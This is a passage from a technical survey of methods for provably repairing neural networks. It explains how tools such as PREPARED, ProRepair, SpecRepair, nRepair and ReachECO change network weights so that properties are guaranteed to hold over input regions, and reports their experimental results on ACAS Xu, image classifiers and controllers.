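where s is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. The line sz never lies above ReLU(z): it is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. So for every x between l and u,

Q ≤ ReLU(wx + b) ≤ P.

The next layer multiplies the unit's output by a weight v and adds a bias d. If v is a positive constant, the result lies between vQ + d and vP + d. If v is a negative constant, the limits swap. When several units feed into a layer, the program adds up their limits. At the output, the LP requires the limits to satisfy the predicate, and it minimises the change to the weights.

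If v were free as well, vP would be a product of two unknowns. PREPARED therefore frees the weights of only the first layer it edits, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones. One APRNN LP frees the same parameters. Tao and Thakur also derive limits of this kind for curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

### Why the LP is sound but can miss repairs

Any solution to the LP is a correct repair, because the true output lies within the limits for every input in the region. But the limits may be wider than the true range of outputs, and the LP then excludes weights that would have worked.

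One reason is the constant s. The earlier network with two hidden units returns ReLU(x) but must be repaired to return at least 0.3 for every x from 0 to 0.2. Suppose only the first unit, ReLU(a₁x + c₁), may change. With s = 1, the LP finds the smallest repair, which raises c₁ from 0 to 0.3. With s = 0.5, the LP requires 0.5(q + c₁) ≥ 0.3. Since q cannot exceed zero, c₁ has to rise to 0.6, twice as far as necessary. With s = 0, the lower limit is always zero, so the LP has no solution.

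Setting s = 1 everywhere can make the lower limit on a unit's output too low. If a unit's input lies between −5 and −1, its output is always zero, but s = 1 gives a lower limit of −5, while s = 0 gives the correct limit of zero. The best constant depends on whether the unit will be on or off after the repair, which is not known when s is chosen.

The limits also treat the units as independent, as interval arithmetic does. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) always equals 1, but the units' separate limits allow any sum from 0 to 2. If the rule requires the output to be at most 1.5, the LP has to change the weights even though the network already satisfies the rule.

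This imprecision allows the LP to represent a box with d varying inputs using only 2d constants instead of its 2^d corners. The size of the LP is polynomial in the size of the network. If edits are restricted to the last few layers, the LP's size depends only on the size of those layers.

### How PREPARED performs

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. They knew of no efficient method to compare it with on such problems, so they built baselines by combining earlier editing methods with a verifier, ending the edit once the verifier could prove the property. One baseline used DL2, which adds a penalty for broken constraints to the training loss, and another used APRNN.

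PREPARED solved all 423 problems that involved a single violated property. Most took under 10 seconds, and none took more than 45. With ten minutes for each problem, the DL2 combination solved 185 and the APRNN combination 117. When each network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems, compared with 45 and 48 for the other two. The competition supplies no test data, so these results do not measure how much the edits reduced accuracy.

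A second experiment did measure accuracy, using a network with 17.2 million weights and biases that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Tao and Thakur took 50 foggy photographs that the network misclassified and required the repaired network to classify them correctly even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.5/255. Before repair, the network classified 79.24% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

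| Method | Photographs meeting the requirement, out of 50 | Accuracy after editing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s |
| DL2 with a verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s |
| SABR with a verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s |
| STAPS with a verifier | 50 | 57.38% | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s |

SABR and STAPS, two training methods for robust classifiers, were faster than PREPARED but lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. APRNN barely changed accuracy but left most of the repair undone. On a larger classifier, with 51.9 million weights and biases, PREPARED again met the requirement for all 50 photographs. It took 663 seconds and lowered accuracy from 28.85% to 28.16%.

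PREPARED's edits carried over less well to other foggy photographs. After those edits, the larger network correctly classified 149 of 200 variants of the edited photographs, compared with about 190 for each of the three methods that used a verifier. Those methods train the network by gradient descent, which may explain why they generalized better. But two of them lost about 8 points of accuracy, and the third had not finished after four hours.

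PREPARED can also enforce a rule from physics. Tao and Thakur trained a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then edited it so that the flow conserved mass for every input in the convex hull of the training points. The error in mass conservation fell from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference data, while the prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents ProGrad, which uses an LP to constrain a network's gradients, rather than its outputs, at listed inputs. These gradients measure how sharply the network responds to changes in its inputs.

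### ProRepair: a target for the early layers

APRNN and PREPARED change the weights of only one layer at a time because a linear program cannot contain products of unknowns. ProRepair, the method of Ma, Wang and colleagues, edits the weights by gradient descent, so it can change several layers at once. It changes all the early layers, which turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and freezes the last few layers, which turn the features into class scores.

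For a single faulty input, the program looks for features that the frozen layers would map to a permitted output. The set of all such features, called the preimage of the permitted outputs, is usually too complicated to compute, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it.

Suppose there are two features, h₁ and h₂, and the predicate requires h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0. The faulty input produces the features (1, 1.5). The program draws a box around this point that extends 0.1 in each direction. The lowest value of h₁ − h₂ in the box is −0.7, so the program moves the centre to the best corner, (1.1, 1.4), and draws a new box there. After three more moves the centre is (1.4, 1.1) and the lowest value in the box is 0.1, so every point in the box satisfies the predicate and the search ends.

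The last layers of a real network contain ReLUs, so the program uses a verifier to compute a linear lower bound on each constraint over the box. Moving to the best corner is then easy, because the signs of a linear function's coefficients show which corner of the box maximizes it.

Gradient descent next adjusts the early layers until the faulty input's features fall inside the box or the output is otherwise correct. The loss measures the distance to the centre of the box rather than to its nearest face, because the distance to the face shrinks to zero as the features approach the box, and the repair could stall just outside.

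### From one input to a region

For a whole region, ProRepair repeats the following steps:

1. Use the verifier's bounds to find the input that seems to break the predicate most, and check whether it really does.
2. Repair the network on the faulty inputs found in this way.
3. Ask the verifier to prove the predicate on the region. If it succeeds, return the network.
4. If it fails, cut the region in half and treat each half as a separate region in the next round.

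The program cuts the region of *inputs* into smaller regions and leaves the size of the feature box unchanged. The verifier's bounds are tighter on these, so a proof may succeed where it failed before, or the bounds may lead to a faulty input that the looser ones did not.

Halving every input of a region with d dimensions would produce 2^d pieces, so ProRepair selects which input to cut. It multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficients in the violated bounds, and cuts the input with the highest score. For example, an input with a range of width 2 and a coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.2, so ProRepair would instead cut one with a range of width 0.5 and a coefficient of 1, which scores 0.5.

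ProRepair stops without a result if there are more than 10,000 regions or a repair step fails. It returns a network only after a proof covers every region, so the method is sound. It is not complete, because gradient descent can get stuck and the bounds can remain too loose.

### How ProRepair performs

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2. In their version, the property requires clear-of-conflict to have the lowest score whenever the intruder is distant and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 4.4 seconds on average and at most 21. APRNN repaired eight, taking 20 to 26 seconds each, even though the researchers had already divided the region into more than 500 pieces for it. On N₂,₉, the network from the earlier experiments, ProRepair succeeded in 7.8 seconds with 424 pieces, while APRNN failed.

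The scoring rule for cuts contributed to this result. When the program instead always cut the input with the widest range, it repaired 34 networks and needed more than twice as many pieces on average.

These figures do not show whether the repaired networks still give good advice elsewhere. The original training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, and the researchers did not measure these networks' accuracy. They could have compared each repaired network with its original on sampled inputs, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did.

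The image experiments fill part of this gap. On the digit classifier, ProRepair handled 16 varying pixels in under a second and preserved the network's accuracy. APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 varying inputs, 48 of 50 with 100, and 41 of 50 with 160, in about two seconds or less on average. It also repaired 49 of 50 digits with all 784 pixels varying, but each pixel could change by at most 0.001.

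ProRepair's success depended heavily on the verifier. With simple interval bounds instead of the more precise linear ones, it succeeded in only 11 of 50 attempts when 100 inputs varied, and in none when 160 did.

Editing the early layers often did less damage than editing the later ones. In one test, the networks had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training to force a particular answer. The researchers repaired them using 50 images that contained the trigger. On one CIFAR-10 network, ProRepair lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.5% to 88.8%, while APRNN lowered it to 42.6% and decoupled repair to 13.8%. On another, accuracy was 90.5% after ProRepair, slightly below the roughly 92.5% after either of the other methods.

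The comparison put the two LP methods at a disadvantage. To save memory, they could change only 200 or 400 rows of the weight matrix in these large networks, so the solver had fewer weights over which to spread the correction. Ma, Wang and colleagues followed APRNN's original settings, and the limit reflects how much memory the method needs, but the loss of accuracy may not come entirely from the choice of layer.

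### ProF and the last layer

ProF, the fairness-repair method of Ma, Xuan and colleagues, combines gradient descent for the early layers with a solver for the last one.

When the features lie in a simple box, ProF's duality argument gives the solver the same condition as in PREPARED. Suppose a feature h always lies between l and u, and w is an unknown weight. Then a lower limit q on wh must satisfy q ≤ wl and q ≤ wu. This step loses no precision, because the last layer has no ReLU and the method needs no constant s. Any imprecision comes from the bounds on the features.

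This makes the last layer the easiest place to guarantee a region, as it was for a list of points. The frozen layers can still make the repair impossible. If they produce almost the same features for two inputs that need different decisions, no change to the last layer can separate those inputs reliably.

### Does an efficient guarantee still require a single layer?

The four tools differ in how many layers they edit:

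| Tool | Layers whose weights change | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| APRNN | One per LP, or several if the user runs LPs in sequence | Constraints at the region's corners |
| PREPARED | One | Limits on each unit, computed within the LP |
| ProRepair | All except the last few | A verifier's proof after the edit |
| ProF | The last by solver, the earlier ones by gradient descent | Bounds on the last layer's inputs |

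APRNN and PREPARED also change the biases of later layers.

ProRepair can guarantee a whole region without limiting the repair to a single layer, at least on small networks. It edits many layers and still repairs an ACAS Xu network in seconds, because the verifier works with fixed weights and never has to multiply one unknown by another. The proof becomes the hard part instead of the repair, so the method works only where a verifier can decide whether the property holds, if necessary after splitting the region many times.

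An LP still requires the restriction, but PREPARED solves a single LP of known size, with no learning rate to choose and no risk of working through thousands of pieces and then failing. It has also given guarantees for boxes in which every pixel varies, on networks with tens of millions of weights. Ma, Wang and colleagues did not compare ProRepair with PREPARED, and the two groups used different networks and regions, so it is unclear which would do better on the same problem.

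The earlier single-layer methods can prove that a layer has no repair of the kind they search for, but these four tools cannot. When decoupled repair finds no solution, none exists among the changes it can make to that layer's value weights. When PREPARED finds none, the limits may have been too loose, and when ProRepair finds none, gradient descent or the verifier may have failed, so a developer still doesn't know whether the layer can be repaired.

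## Repairing the whole network with a verifier in the loop

ProRepair alternates between repairing a network and running a verifier to try to prove that it meets the constraints, as Goldberger and colleagues did earlier for the output layer. Because the weights are fixed whenever the verifier runs, the repair step can change any of them, and several tools change all the layers at once. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when this cycle is certain to end.

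### The loop

The loop needs a number that measures how well an output obeys the predicate. Boetius and colleagues use a satisfaction function s, which is at least zero exactly when the predicate holds. For an ankle angle α that must not exceed 24 degrees, s = 24 − α, so an angle of 26 gives −2. When a predicate combines several inequalities, s is the smallest of their margins if all must hold and the largest if at least one must hold, so the loop can also handle a predicate with an "or".

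The loop starts with an empty list of inputs and repeats three steps:

1. Find weights θ that minimise a chosen cost, such as the training loss, while s(N(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every input x on the list.
2. Search the whole repair region for the input with the lowest value of s.
3. If that value is at least zero, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and return to step 1.

The list of inputs is always finite, but a successful exit still guarantees that the constraint holds over the whole region, because the verifier's last search covered all of it. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the repair step found the weights.

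If step 1 is solved exactly, the final repair is also optimal. The list contains only some of the inputs in the region, so the best weights for the list do at least as well on the objective as the best weights for the whole region. If they also satisfy the constraint across the whole region, they are optimal there too. Boetius and colleagues prove this for any problem of this form. Gradient descent on a real network is not exact, so in practice the repaired network is guaranteed to meet the constraint but may not be optimal.

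The loop can fail to exit if gradient descent cannot correct an input on the list or if the verifier runs out of time. It can also run forever if both steps keep succeeding but each repair removes one violation and exposes another.

### When the loop is certain to end

A one-parameter model shows how the loop can run forever. Its output is θ − x for inputs x from 0 to 1, the output must never be negative, and each repair minimizes |θ|. The best repair is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1, and a single repair then sets θ to 1.

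Many verifiers instead stop at the first violation they find. Such an early-exit verifier might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3. Each repair raises θ just far enough to correct the latest input, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. Boetius and colleagues use this example to prove that early-exit verifiers cannot guarantee termination, even for linear models.

If the verifier always returns the worst violation, the loop provably ends for linear models when the region is a polytope and the predicate is linear. The worst violation is then at a corner of the polytope. There are finitely many corners, and once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, the repaired model cannot violate the predicate there again. The same reasoning covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input grows.

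The argument also applies to repairing the output layer of a ReLU network, where the corners of the linear regions stay fixed. A loop that adds these corners must end, either with a repair or with a proof that changing the output layer alone can't repair the network, although it may take a very long time. If the hidden layers also change, the next violation can appear somewhere new.

Boetius and colleagues also construct a small ReLU network on which the loop never ends, even with worst violations. Its two outputs are

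y₁ = ReLU(2 − ReLU(θ)), y₂ = ReLU(ReLU(θ) − ReLU(x + 2)),

and only θ may change. The rule is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1 for every real number x, and the cost is y₁. Setting θ = 1 satisfies the rule everywhere at a cost of 1. But any θ of 2 or more brings the cost down to zero, so the repair step prefers a large θ whenever the inputs on the list allow it. With θ = 2, the verifier can return x = 0, where both outputs are zero. The repair step raises θ to 3, the verifier returns x = 1, the repair step raises θ to 4, and so on.

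This example needs an unbounded range of inputs, whereas ACAS Xu properties and image robustness concern bounded boxes. For ReLU networks on bounded regions, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends. Citing their work, Kresse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that repair by fine-tuning guarantees neither termination nor progress.

Finding the worst violations matters less in practice than in theory. Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on tasks that included 50 repairs of a digit classifier and 34 of ACAS Xu networks. Repair usually took fewer rounds with worst violations, but finding them took so long that repair was faster with the early-exit verifier in most cases.

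A falsifier, which looks for violations quickly but cannot prove that none exist, saved more time. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based falsifier was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations. The loop can therefore use the falsifier until it finds no more violations, and only then call the verifier.

For linear regression, the loop is unnecessary once the corners are known. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 small models that predict a record's position in a database. Each model has one input, so each property has two corners, and a quadratic program with two constraints per property finds the best repair whenever one exists. Under the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after this repair, compared with 58% for SpecRepair, a tool that uses the loop. SpecRepair therefore failed on at least 14 repairable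 models.

### SpecRepair: retraining with a growing penalty

SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, replaces the hard constraints of step 1 with penalties. For counterexamples x₁, x₂, … it minimises

L(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −s(N(xᵢ; θ))),

where L is the original training loss. Every penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1. The program trains the network, checks the counterexamples, doubles the weight of each one that remains, and trains again. A violation of 2 thus adds 2 to the loss at first, then 4, then 8, until removing it is worth some loss of accuracy elsewhere. Training continues from the current weights and can change every layer.

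SpecRepair finds counterexamples by running a general-purpose global optimizer on s. The optimizer needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture. When it finds no more violations, SpecRepair runs the verifier, ERAN, and one run is usually enough. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that searching for the worst violation led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first. Boetius and colleagues later found no such practical disadvantage for early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first violation.

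The main test used ACAS Xu. In 33 of the 36 repair tasks, the network had to satisfy property 2, which here requires only that the clear-of-conflict score not be the highest of the five. Each tool had three hours per task. The researchers measured accuracy as how often the repaired network gave the same advice as the original on sampled inputs.

| Tool | Repaired | Median agreement with the original | Median error in the scores | Median time |
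|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
| Goldberger and colleagues' method | 0 of 35 | – | – | 10,832 s |

SpecRepair and nRepair repaired about the same number of networks. SpecRepair took much longer, but its repaired networks produced scores far closer to the original ones because its loss penalises any deviation from them.

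All the successful repairs concerned property 2. No tool completed the other three tasks, which were property 7 on N₁,₉, property 8 on N₂,₉, and a set of five properties at once on N₂,₉. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the property 8 fault on ten two-dimensional slices by changing only the output layer of N₂,₉. SpecRepair had to remove it from the full five-dimensional box, a much stronger requirement, and ran out of time. ProRepair later improved on the times in the table, needing only seconds per network for a stricter version of property 2.

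Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also repaired a digit classifier so that its answer on a given image would not change if every pixel's value shifted by up to 0.03. SpecRepair succeeded for all 100 images, taking a median of 164 seconds each, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. When repairing the classifier for several images at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts with ten images and in three of four attempts with 25.

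On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, SpecRepair completed 88 of 100 repairs in a median time of 71 minutes. DL2 completed all 100 but took more than seven hours. The network's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6% with SpecRepair and to 61.8% with DL2, probably because the repair also continued its training.

### Working with regions instead of single violations

SpecRepair adds a few inputs to its list each round. Reachability analysis can provide broader information, because it computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from a region of inputs. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) builds a repair method on this analysis. According to Refaeli and Katz, the method uses the analysis to enrich the training data. The repair itself is still training, so it can change every layer.

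Another approach is to split the region into smaller parts. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method listed in the table as nRepair. nRepair first tries to verify the property on the whole region. If that fails, it cuts the region in half and treats each half separately. Parts that pass keep the original network. When a part still fails and cannot be cut further, nRepair copies the network and repairs the copy for that part alone.

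To repair a copy, the program uses one counterexample to compute how strongly each neuron's output affects the violation. It picks the neuron with the largest effect and replaces its output with a constant, shifted in the direction that reduces the violation. It then runs the verifier on the small part and adjusts more neurons if necessary, up to a fixed number. Dong and colleagues use a single counterexample because the violations in a small part tend to be similar, so correcting one often corrects the rest.

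The finished system checks which part of the input space an input belongs to and sends it to the matching copy. An input outside the faulty parts goes to the original network, so its output cannot change. The system is more complicated than the original network because it needs a gate and possibly many copies. The system's output can also jump where two parts meet, as in a decoupled network.

Dong and colleagues ran 587 repair tasks on 41 networks. They succeeded on 98.46% of the tasks for ACAS Xu, 94.77% for handwritten digits and 96.67% for CIFAR-10. The average repair took 6.5 minutes on ACAS Xu, 2.7 on handwritten digits and 2.07 on CIFAR-10. The repaired networks agreed with the originals 97.51% of the time. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured lower agreement for the same method, 87.6%, but only on ACAS Xu.

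In tests by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, the method repaired the digit classifier for 84 of 100 single images, but failed in all ten attempts to repair it for ten images at once.

### A single-layer method in the same loop

The repair step can also be a single-layer method. In the supplement to their prosthesis paper, Majd and colleagues put NNRepLayer's mixed-integer program in a loop with a verifier. The program repairs the chosen layer on the current samples, the verifier returns new samples that break the predicate, and the cycle repeats. If the loop ends, the predicate holds on the whole repair region, including unsampled inputs. Majd and colleagues prove this but report no experiments with the loop.

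The algorithm, as written, gives the program only the newest samples in each round, so a repair could bring back a violation that an earlier repair had removed. Keeping every sample on the list would prevent this, but each sample would add binary variables to the program.

In return, this loop can prove that no repair exists, which retraining cannot do. A repair for the region must also work for every input on the list. So if the solver proves that no setting of the layer satisfies the list, that layer has no repair for the region, at least within the cap on weight changes. A few inputs may be enough to prove this. The two-unit network from the earlier examples has no last-layer repair if its output must be high at 0.2 and 0.6 but low at 0.4.

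In the prosthesis experiments, Majd and colleagues found no feasible last-layer repair for the limit on the rate of change or for the if-then rule, even on their 150 samples. A loop restricted to the last layer would have stopped in the first round, and the developer could then have tried repairing a hidden layer.

### 3M-DNN: several layers, one problem at a time

Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, changes more than a single layer but less than the whole network. It cuts the network in two and repairs one layer in each part, using the verifier-based method of Goldberger and colleagues. The hard part is choosing the values that the first part should pass to the second.

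For every choice of values, the two single-layer repairs have a total cost, and 3M-DNN searches for the choice with the lowest. Refaeli and Katz plotted this cost for a cut through two units and found that it is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a choice that is only locally best. They restrict the search to a grid on which each unit's value changes in steps of, for example, 0.5, and compare three ways of exploring it:

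- Random search picks grid points at random.
- Greedy search starts from the original values, tries raising and lowering each unit by one step, and moves to the cheapest result.
- Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go, simulates several steps ahead, so it can pass through expensive choices to reach cheaper ones.

Each greedy move takes a lot of computation. With 20 units at the cut, there are 40 neighbouring grid points, and each requires two single-layer repairs.

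Refaeli and Katz first compared the searches on 100 repairs of a digit classifier with one faulty image each. The largest weight change averaged 0.0133 for greedy search, 0.0139 for tree search and 0.152 for random search. Average accuracy after repair was 94.3% for greedy and tree search but only 68.7% for random search. With two faulty images per repair, the largest weight change averaged 0.0463, 0.0478 and 0.197, respectively. Looking further ahead, as tree search does, helped in some cases but not on average.

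The greedy search starts with the values at the cut unchanged, so the first part needs no change and repairing the last layer of the second part is ordinary output-layer repair. The search can then look for improvements on this single-layer answer. It found very little improvement on average in the larger comparison, where two-layer and single-layer repair gave nearly the same results.

The search may miss a smaller repair because the best values may lie between grid points, beyond a locally best choice, or in a part of the grid that it did not reach in time. Cutting the network at a different place might also have allowed a smaller change. In the toy example with a total change of 2.11, each part's repair is the smallest possible for the chosen values, but Refaeli and Katz do not claim that 2.11 is the smallest two-layer repair. Like NNRepLayer on its own, 3M-DNN corrects a finite list of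 inputs, so it would need an outer verification loop to guarantee that the constraints hold throughout a region.

### When safety depends on a sequence of outputs

Constraining each of a controller's outputs separately may not prevent a failure in time, because each action changes the next input. Suppose a car is 4 metres from a wall and travelling at 3 metres per second. Each second, its controller either holds the speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by 1 metre per second. The car then travels at the resulting speed until the next decision.

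If the controller holds the speed at 4 metres from the wall, the car ends the step 1 metre away. Even braking then moves it 2 metres forward, so it crashes. A predicate that forbids only actions leading to an immediate collision would allow holding the speed at 4 metres, and no action could satisfy it at 1 metre. Braking at 4 metres and at every later step would have stopped the car 1 metre from the wall.

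ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, finds such earlier corrections. At each step, it computes a set of boxes that contains every state the system could reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows one more safe step than before. In the example, it would find no safe action at 1 metre, go back to 4 metres, and find that braking twice keeps the car safe for two steps. It would then resume the forward analysis to check the later steps.

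Fixing two failures may require different actions in the same situation. ReachECO therefore collects all the constraints and searches for one controller that satisfies them together. It can also mark states with no safe continuation, such as 1 metre at 3 metres per second, so that later repairs avoid them.

ReachECO makes different edits from those in the rest of the literature. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent but run as Boolean circuits. A repair patches the circuit to change the action in chosen boxes and leaves the action in every other box unchanged.

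The boxes and replacement actions are finite in number, so the possible repairs are too. Kresse and colleagues prove that their procedure terminates and that any controller it certifies is safe for the number of steps analysed. If the reachable set stops growing, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. If the search tries every action, the procedure is also complete relative to its estimate of the reachable states, but it can miss a repair if that estimate is too coarse. In tests, ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a car.

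Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a controller that was safe until a new obstacle appeared. Its original proof of safety is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state x that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) at every other state, where x′ is the next state and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

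If B is at most zero now, the third condition keeps it at most zero at the next step, so the system never reaches a state where B is positive. These conditions cover an unlimited number of steps, so the steps don't have to be computed one by one. In this method, B is itself a neural network.

When an obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it with some margin and leave the controller and certificate outside the box unchanged. Inside, they first try to repair only the certificate by solving a linear program. This changes the proof but not the system's movements, so it can succeed only if the controller already avoids the obstacle. If it fails, they adjust the controller and the certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain both within the box. Finally, they check the transitions into and out of the box, because two certificates that are valid separately may not be consistent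 at the border.

They tested the method on four control benchmarks with five new obstacles. It restored safety in every case, within tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most. Where retraining succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals, but part of the loss may be unavoidable if a controller has to go around a new obstacle.

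### What verifiers can prove, and about which arithmetic

A repair loop can guarantee only what its verifier can prove. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on shared problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on each layer's outputs and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It runs on GPUs, supports convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and entered every benchmark. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with image classifiers such as VGG16 and vision transformers.

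A verifier that enters a benchmark may not solve all of it, and Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Time limits also matter more for repair than for a single proof, because a repair loop can run the verifier many times. The competition allows up to six hours per benchmark, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem if there are 100 problems. At that rate, verification would take 72 minutes over 20 rounds of repair.

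Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Processors and software libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

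This caused a problem for the competition because earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. One tool could then prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and checked the result with no tolerance. A tool still received full points if its input was valid and the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

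Repaired networks are especially likely to have outputs at or very near their limits. Linear programs tend to leave outputs exactly on the limit, and SpecRepair's penalty falls to zero as soon as an output reaches it. A verifier may correctly prove that an ankle angle never exceeds 24 degrees in real arithmetic, while the deployed network returns 24.000002 because of rounding. A slightly stricter limit helps here too, but the developer still has to work out how large rounding errors can become on the hardware and software that will run the network.

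## How much other behaviour a repair disturbs

A proof that a repaired network obeys its predicate covers only the repair region. Many methods alter a single layer, keep the weight changes small, or do both, on the assumption that the network will then behave almost as before outside that region. The two-unit network from the earlier examples shows how this assumption can fail.

### Three repairs of the same size

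The network returns x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and its output must be at least 0.3 for every x from 0 to 0.2. Any one of three changes to the output layer achieves this: raising the bias b to 0.3, raising the second unit's weight v₂ to 0.3, or raising both to 0.15.

| Repair | Sum of the weight changes | Largest weight change | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
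| None | – | – | 0 | 1.5 |
| b = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| v₂ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| b = v₂ = 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.65 |

The rule at x = 0 requires v₂ + b to be at least 0.3, so no repair of this layer has a smaller sum. A solver that minimises the sum could return any of the three repairs. Only v₂ = 0.3 leaves the output unchanged for every input above 1, because the second hidden unit is off there and its weight has no effect. On negative inputs, however, this repair changes the output the most, and the change grows as x falls. Setting b = v₂ = 0.15 makes the largest change to either parameter as small as possible, but it alters the output for every input.

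The size of a weight change also depends on how the network is scaled. Suppose the second hidden unit were ReLU(10 − 10x) instead of ReLU(1 − x). The network would compute the same function, because v₂ is zero. But setting v₂ to 0.03 would have the same effect as setting it to 0.3 did before, and a solver minimising the sum would always choose it.

A small weight change limits the change in behaviour, but the limit depends on the values the weights multiply. If each weight and bias in the output layer changes by at most δ, an output changes by at most δ(1 + S), where S is the sum of the hidden values. The smaller of the two ACAS Xu repairs by Majd and colleagues changed no weight by more than 0.000098, so at an input where the hidden values add up to 1,000, each output moves by at most about 0.1. Their robot repair changed a weight by 2.45, which would allow a change of about 27 even if the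 hidden values added up to 10. When the repaired layer is a hidden layer, later layers can magnify the change.

Freezing the other layers does not stop a repair from disturbing other behaviour, because every input still passes through the repaired layer. Fu and Li describe the one-layer restriction as a structural constraint that does not limit how much the function changes. The SqueezeNet repairs, for example, reduced accuracy by 5.3 to 58.8 points, depending on the layer.

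### Protecting behaviour with data or constraints

The training loss in Majd and colleagues' objective limits changes to the network's outputs only where there are samples. Suppose the samples for the two-unit network are 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 2, with the original outputs as targets. Minimising the squared error alone, subject to the rule at 0 and 0.2, gives v₁ = 1.24, v₂ = 0.74 and b = −0.44. The weights change more than in the table, but the squared error is slightly lower than with v₂ = 0.3 (0.138 compared with 0.148). The outputs at 1.5 and 2 are 1.42 and 2.04, close to the originals. At x = −1, where there is no sample, the output rises from 0 to 1.04, a larger change than any of the three repairs in the table makes there. Majd and colleagues' objective also penalises the largest weight change, which discourages such solutions but does not rule them out.

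Other methods use samples to test the repair instead of including them in the objective. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if accuracy on clean samples falls by no more than a chosen tolerance. Like drawdown, this criterion measures only the net loss of accuracy.

Explicit constraints give stronger protection. If the two-unit network must still return exactly 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, then v₁ must stay at 1 and b at 0, so the only possible repairs set v₂ to at least 0.3. The network is affine above 1, so these two constraints preserve its output for every input there. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ACAS Xu repair similarly benefited from constraints on inputs the network already handled correctly.

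Each constraint also removes possible repairs. If the network must return 0 at x = −1 as well, v₂ must be zero, and no repair of the output layer exists. The developer then has to allow some change at that input, drop one of the constraints or repair another layer.

Safe weight changes can also be identified in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest region of a simple shape, such as a box, around the current weights in which every setting provably meets a performance requirement. It then moves any proposed update to the nearest point inside that region.

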